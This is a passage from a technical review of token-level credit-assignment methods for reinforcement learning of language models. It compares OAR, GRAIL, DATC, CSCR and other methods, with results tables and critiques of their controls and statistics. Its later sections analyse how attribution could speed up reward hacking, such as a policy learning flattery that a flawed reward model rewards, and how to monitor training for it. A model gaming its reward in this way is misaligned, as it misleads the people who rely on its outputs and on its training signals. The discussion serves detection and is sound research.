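| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

Random weights didn't help, so uneven credit alone doesn't explain the gains. The bonus for uncertain tokens, which involves no attribution, produced between a quarter and three fifths of OAR-P's improvement. OAR-P beat OAR-G by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, although OAR-P's update stage took three times as long. Without the spread over repeated training runs, a lead that small doesn't show that masking is better.

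The paper checks the scores by replacing tokens in 500 solutions with the policy's second choice and having the policy write a new ending. A token counted as pivotal if the final answer changed from right to wrong. The highest-ranked tokens under OAR-P included more pivotal tokens than those under OAR-G, which in turn included more than those ranked highest by uncertainty. The paper doesn't report how well the two OAR rankings agree. Both could place many pivotal tokens near the top and still differ on most of the others.

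The conversion into weights made a bigger difference than the choice between masking and gradients. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, OAR-G and OAR-P reached 78.7% and 78.4%. With the same gradient scores but other thresholds, the results were:

| Rule for the weights | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, all weights equal | 75.8 |
| Threshold at 0.3 | 78.1 |
| Threshold at 0.7 | 74.2 |
| Only lower the weights of unimportant tokens | 70.1 |
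| Only raise the weights of important tokens | 61.3 |

The collapse in the last row is puzzling because that rule gives the most important token only three times the weight of the least important one, which is milder than the default. Random weights between 0 and 1 vary far more, yet they did little harm. The run was also unstable, so something other than the weights may have caused the collapse.

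### Masked calculations and answer gradients

Two other methods also use the policy's own answer instead of a reward model. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) replace each of up to ten spans of a solution, such as equations and sentences, with an equal number of padding tokens. A span's score is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the answer that follows. They rescale the scores within the solution to weights between 0.5 and 4, then multiply the advantages of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by these weights.

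They trained three models on grade-school mathematics problems, with three runs per setting. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Weights | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (DAPO) | 83.4 | 85.6 | 78.2 |
| From masking | 84.3 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| Random | 82.5 | 85.8 | 78.1 |
| Inverted (most to the least important spans) | 81.9 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The gains over DAPO are small, and only the one for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant at the end of training. The method doesn't rescale its weights to average 1, so larger updates could explain some of the gain. Random weights are a useful control for this. They averaged 2.25, and the reported shares imply that the method's weights averaged between about 2.0 and 2.5. Updates in the two settings were therefore similar in overall scale, and masking still did better than random weights on all three models.

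Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important, and 3.5% of spans made the answer less likely. About a tenth of the spans had reported drops of more than 500. In natural logarithms, a drop of 500 would divide the answer's probability by about 10^217, which is implausible for a single short number. The scores may cover more text than the answer or use a different scale.

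On programming problems, the method gave no consistent improvement. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that a program needs many parts to be correct at once, so no single span stands out. Also, their rules for finding spans detect arithmetic, not loops or function calls.

*GRAIL* takes the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding, multiplies the gradient and embedding entry by entry, and uses the length of the resulting vector as the token's score. Gradient times embedding sums the products instead, so positive and negative ones can cancel. If the embedding is (3, 1) and the gradient is (1, −2), the products are 3 and −2, so the *GRAIL* score is about 3.6 and the sum is 1. The *GRAIL* score therefore measures sensitivity but doesn't estimate the effect of any particular replacement.

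A token with an average log-score gets a weight of 1. Each standard deviation above or below the average raises or lowers the weight by 0.5, within limits of 0.5 and 5. The answer tokens always get a weight of 5, because their gradients would otherwise give them too little. This fixed weight doesn't come from attribution, and the reported experiments don't test it separately.

Average accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.3 points over GRPO on five models. But for the two Qwen3 models, the headline figures come from using the weights only in responses with wrong answers:

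| Responses in which the weights apply | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.20 | 57.72 |
| Correct only | 53.33 | 58.20 |
| Wrong only | 58.86 | 62.04 |
| All | 58.15 | 58.79 |

On the larger model, applying the weights to all responses gives a gain of only 1.1 points. The paper chose the best variant on the same problems it used for the main comparison, which tends to overstate the gain. It also reran OAR-G, which beat GRPO by 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B but fell 2.0 points behind it on Qwen3-8B. OAR-G's advantage was therefore inconsistent, at least in a competitor's implementation.

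All of these scores miss confident errors, because the tokens that support a wrong answer can have clear, stable scores. The verifier's reward then determines whether training encourages or discourages those tokens. Open-ended questions usually have no verifier or short answer, so these results provide little evidence about attributing a reward model's score.

### DATC: would this update raise the reward?

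In October 2026, Hu and colleagues introduced DATC, which uses a reward model. It estimates whether the change GRPO is about to make at a token would raise the reward, rather than how much that token contributed to the reward.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the reward model on the response and compute the input gradient g at each position.
2. For every token b in the vocabulary, compute C(b) = g·(e_b − n), where e_b is its embedding and n is the policy's average embedding at that position. C(b) estimates how much better b would score there than the policy's usual choice.
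3. Compute the credit d = [p(a)C(a) − Σ p(b)²C(b)] / s, where a is the token in the response, p(b) is the policy's probability for b, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and s is the scale GRPO uses to normalise the group's rewards.
4. Standardise d within the response and apply a softmax to A × d, raising the temperature until every weight is between 0.25 and 4.

The formula for d comes from following the update through the softmax that produces the policy's probabilities. Making one token more likely makes others less likely, so the effect on the reward depends on what they would have scored. Suppose the policy considers only two tokens, and the reward model's gradient suggests that the one it wrote scores Δ points more than the other. If its probability was p, then

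d = 2p(1 − p)²Δ / s.

At p = 0.5, d is 0.25Δ/s. At p = 0.99, it is only 0.0002Δ/s, because there is almost no probability left to shift. A token can therefore be essential to the reward and still have a d near zero because the policy was already very likely to generate it. Leave-one-out would give that token a high score. A low d does not mean that DATC misrepresents the reward model, since d and leave-one-out measure different things.

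Hu and colleagues trained on general instructions using a Skywork reward model. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base after a short round of ordinary supervised training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to a reference response.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Reward on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 | 7.99 | 13.35 |
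| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 | 10.87 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 | 7.66 | 10.96 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 32.62 | 26.99 | 7.51 | 10.73 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 | 6.93 | 6.14 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00 | 3.15 | 6.53 | 3.75 |

The shuffled version keeps each response's set of weights but assigns them to different tokens. This lowers the AlpacaEval score by 17 points, to below plain GRPO's, so the gain depends on which tokens get which weights. Seven people compared the four methods' responses to 120 prompts without knowing which method produced each response. DATC's response won on 65% of the prompts, GRPO's on 17%, P2T's on 15% and RED's on 3%.

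DATC also had higher averages than GRPO on every measure in three other settings, but the gains were often smaller. With the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, the average AlpacaEval score was 72.80 for GRPO and 73.66 for DATC, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 1.59 across DATC's three runs. With the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 21.61 for GRPO and 27.08 for DATC.

To test the role of direction, Hu and colleagues replaced d with the product of the lengths of the two vectors it compares, which is never negative. AlpacaEval fell to 1.53 and the reward to −4.02, well below where training started. This doesn't show that gradient sizes are useless, because the softmax still uses A times the score, which gives a token with a large value a high weight in good responses and a low one in bad responses. If such a token appears equally often in both, with A = 1 and −1 and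 weights of 4 and 0.25, its average push is +1.9 instead of zero. Training therefore makes these tokens more likely whether or not they raise the reward. OAR's unsigned weights avoid this because they don't depend on A.

They also compared DATC's predicted advantage over GRPO with an estimate that accounts for how one change to the model's weights affects all positions together. Over 100 batches, the two had a Spearman correlation of 0.62, and both showed an advantage for DATC in every batch. But both use the same reward-model gradients, and neither is based on scoring new or edited responses, so the agreement doesn't show that the gradients predict real changes in reward.

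### Why P2T gained nothing in this test

In Wu and colleagues' tests, P2T raised one mathematics model's accuracy by 5.8 points over GRPO, but in Hu and colleagues' tests the two methods were indistinguishable. Several causes are plausible, but Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference or describe how they adapted P2T.

P2T was designed for a process reward model that scores every reasoning step, and 2.6 of the 5.8 points came from those step scores without any gradients. A preference reward model gives only one number for the whole response, which GRPO already uses.

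The bonus may also have become too small to matter. If the whole response counts as one step and has 500 tokens, P2T's bonus averages only 0.1% of the score per token. Unless a few tokens have most of the influence, P2T is then almost the same as GRPO, which would explain why the four results in the table are so close.

P2T's use of absolute values could matter more for general instructions than for mathematics. A helpful response with an irritating phrase may get a good score overall, and P2T would reinforce the phrase along with the parts that raised the score. P2T's rewards also depend on whether the score is positive or negative. This makes sense for a process reward model, where a negative score marks a bad step, but the zero point of a preference reward model is arbitrary.

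Finally, P2T doesn't account for the policy's alternatives. It can give a large bonus to a token that the policy was already almost certain to write, so the update changes little. DATC gives more weight to positions where a change in probability is possible and likely to raise the reward. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Running P2T with signed scores and a softmax capped like DATC's would show how much of the difference comes from the conversion.

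RED's result is harder to explain. Its reward ended well below GRPO's, although RED had reached a higher reward than PPO in all six of its original comparisons. The cause could be unreliable scores for partial responses or a difference in how GRPO uses the token rewards.

### CSCR: when opposite rules both help

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, from July 2026, gives sensitive tokens less weight instead of more. Its method, CSCR, recomputes the log-probability of each token in the policy's own solution under two prompts, one describing the solution as correct and brilliant and the other as wrong and terrible. A token's sensitivity is the larger of the two absolute changes in its log-probability, so it doesn't measure the token's effect on the outcome.

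Of the tokens that both prompts clearly affected, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction under praise and criticism. If these changes reflected each token's contribution to a right answer, praise and criticism should have pushed in opposite directions. The largest changes were mostly in words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while numbers and mathematical symbols barely moved.

CSCR leaves the weight at 1 if the sensitivity s is below 0.05. Above that, the weight is

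w = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − e^(−10(s − 0.05))),

which approaches 0.8 for very sensitive tokens. CSCR then rescales the weights to average 1. Over five sets of competition problems, average accuracy rose from 49.0% with GRPO to 53.7% on Qwen3-1.7B, and from 71.2% to 73.3% on Qwen3-4B.

These gains are large for such a small change. In the paper's sample of solutions, no more than 18% of tokens were above the threshold, and none lost more than a fifth of its weight before rescaling. Giving sensitive tokens slightly more weight also beat GRPO, although by less. If accuracy changed roughly in proportion to small changes in the weights, reversing those changes should turn a gain into a loss. The benefit may therefore come partly from something both rules share, such as uneven weights, or from variation between runs. A comparison with random weights of the same size, repeated over several runs, would help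 distinguish these possibilities.

CSCR doesn't necessarily contradict OAR or the masking results, because "sensitive" has a different meaning in CSCR. The word "therefore" may be very sensitive to praise but have little effect on the answer, and both kinds of method would then reduce its weight. Calculations tend to keep their weight in CSCR and gain weight in Khandoga and colleagues' method, so both rules may move credit from connecting words to mathematics.

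### What a training gain says about the scores

RED's gains under random noise showed that a policy can improve even when the credit for each token is inaccurate. A gain can come from extra information in the scorer, a change in update size, or more training on uncertain tokens.

Shuffling the weights within each response keeps their sizes and tests whether their positions matter. DATC clearly beats its shuffled version, but a rule that only selected numbers or uncertain tokens might do so too. A comparison with a simple rule that uses no attribution is therefore useful, as OAR did with its uncertainty bonus. Inverting the weights is also informative if the inverted weights have the same average and spread as the originals.

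Comparing methods after the same number of updates favors those with slower updates. Khandoga and colleagues' masking made training 32% to 74% longer, but it reached DAPO's final accuracy after 100 to 225 of the 500 updates. Even with the slower updates, this took only 26% to 65% of DAPO's total training time. However, DAPO may also have reached its final accuracy long before the last update. Comparing both methods' accuracy after the same number of hours would avoid this problem.

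Training results vary with the random seed, so a comparison needs several runs with different seeds. *GRAIL* reports a p-value of about one in 80 million from 30 comparisons across models and problem sets. But it lists only one seed in its settings, so these comparisons come from five pairs of training runs, and results from the same pair aren't independent. If each method were equally likely to win on each model, *GRAIL* would win all five by chance one time in 32. That is some evidence for *GRAIL*, but much weaker evidence than the reported p-value would be.

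None of these controls tests faithfulness, which still requires editing responses and scoring them again.

### Learning the reward model's mistakes faster

Faithful attribution can make a flawed reward model more harmful. Suppose a 100-token response opens with five tokens of flattery, which raise the reward but don't help the reader. GRPO gives those tokens 5% of the total weight. If attribution gives each flattery token a weight of 4, their share rises to 20%, and the average weight of the other 95 tokens falls to 0.84.

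A model trained with GRPO would also learn to flatter, because flattering responses score higher on average. But it would learn this more slowly, because the signal is noisier and most of each update goes to the rest of the response. Accurate attribution removes some of that protection. Gradient attribution adds another risk because it favors changes that raise the score steeply near the current text, and those may exploit quirks that the reward model's training data never corrected.

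Hu and colleagues report both the training reward and judgements from other models, which allows a rough check. If DATC mainly exploited flaws, its extra reward should improve the win rate less than GRPO's did. The table shows the gains in points, with GRPO's measured from the model at the start of reinforcement learning and DATC's measured from GRPO.

| Policy | Reward, GRPO | AlpacaEval, GRPO | Further reward, DATC | Further AlpacaEval, DATC |
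|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.12 | 30.39 | 2.48 | 12.18 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 2.32 | 9.45 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 12.63 | 5.71 | 7.25 | 2.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 19.87 | 10.14 | 5.12 | 5.47 |

The results show no consistent sign that DATC's additional reward brought less improvement in win rate per point than the reward gained under GRPO. For Qwen3-14B-Base, win rate rose by 4.3 points per point of reward under GRPO and by 4.9 per point of DATC's additional reward. The ratio also rose for the instruction-tuned Llama model, from 0.5 to 1.1. It fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B-Base, from 0.45 to 0.39, and sharply for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, from 4.1 to 1.3, although DATC's gain on the latter is within the variation between runs. By contrast, the judges saw less improvement than the reward suggested in SCAR's summaries and in half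 of RED's comparisons.

This check is limited because win rates don't rise in proportion to quality, and the judge may share some of the reward model's preferences. The human comparison supports DATC's gains on Qwen3-14B-Base, but not in the other settings. Training lasted only 250 updates, and all methods penalized responses longer than 1,024 tokens, which limits one common flaw, excessive length. A more direct test would give a reward model a known flaw, such as extra points for a particular phrase, and compare how quickly the phrase spreads under GRPO and under attribution.

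### Warning signs during training

Response length is the easiest sign to monitor. In both settings with base models, DATC produced shorter responses than GRPO towards the end of training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Base, DATC's responses averaged 498 tokens and GRPO's averaged 605, so longer responses can't explain the higher reward. With the instruction-tuned Qwen model, DATC's responses were longer than GRPO's, and the judges saw little improvement. A result like this should be checked by comparing responses of similar length.

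Sudden changes in length can signal a collapse. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* tested a rule that set the sign of a token's advantage by the direction of the token's probability shift. The rule reversed the sign for only about 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but within about 30 updates the policy was repeating words such as "the" and "but" until it reached the limit of 20,480 tokens. When CSCR reduced the weights of sensitive tokens too much, responses instead shrank to about 6,000 or 2,000 tokens. The reward fell to nearly zero in all these cases because a verifier checked the answers.

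With a flawed reward model, repetition or padding may keep the reward high, so the reward curve alone can miss the problem. It helps to track how often phrases repeat and which tokens regularly receive the largest weights. If greetings, headings or compliments dominate that list, the policy may be learning the reward model's preferences for form. OAR also monitors how concentrated the weights are, using

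(sum of w)² / (T × sum of w²),

where T is the number of tokens. Equal weights give 1. If a tenth of the tokens have a weight of 4 and the rest have 0.67, the result is 0.5, which means that the update is about as concentrated as if half the tokens had equal weight and the others had none.

The clearest warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while an independent grader's scores level off or fall. The grader should not be the reward model used for training or a closely related model, since both could share the same flaw. Scoring responses to a fixed set of prompts with both at regular intervals shows when the scores diverge, so training can return to the last policy saved before that point.
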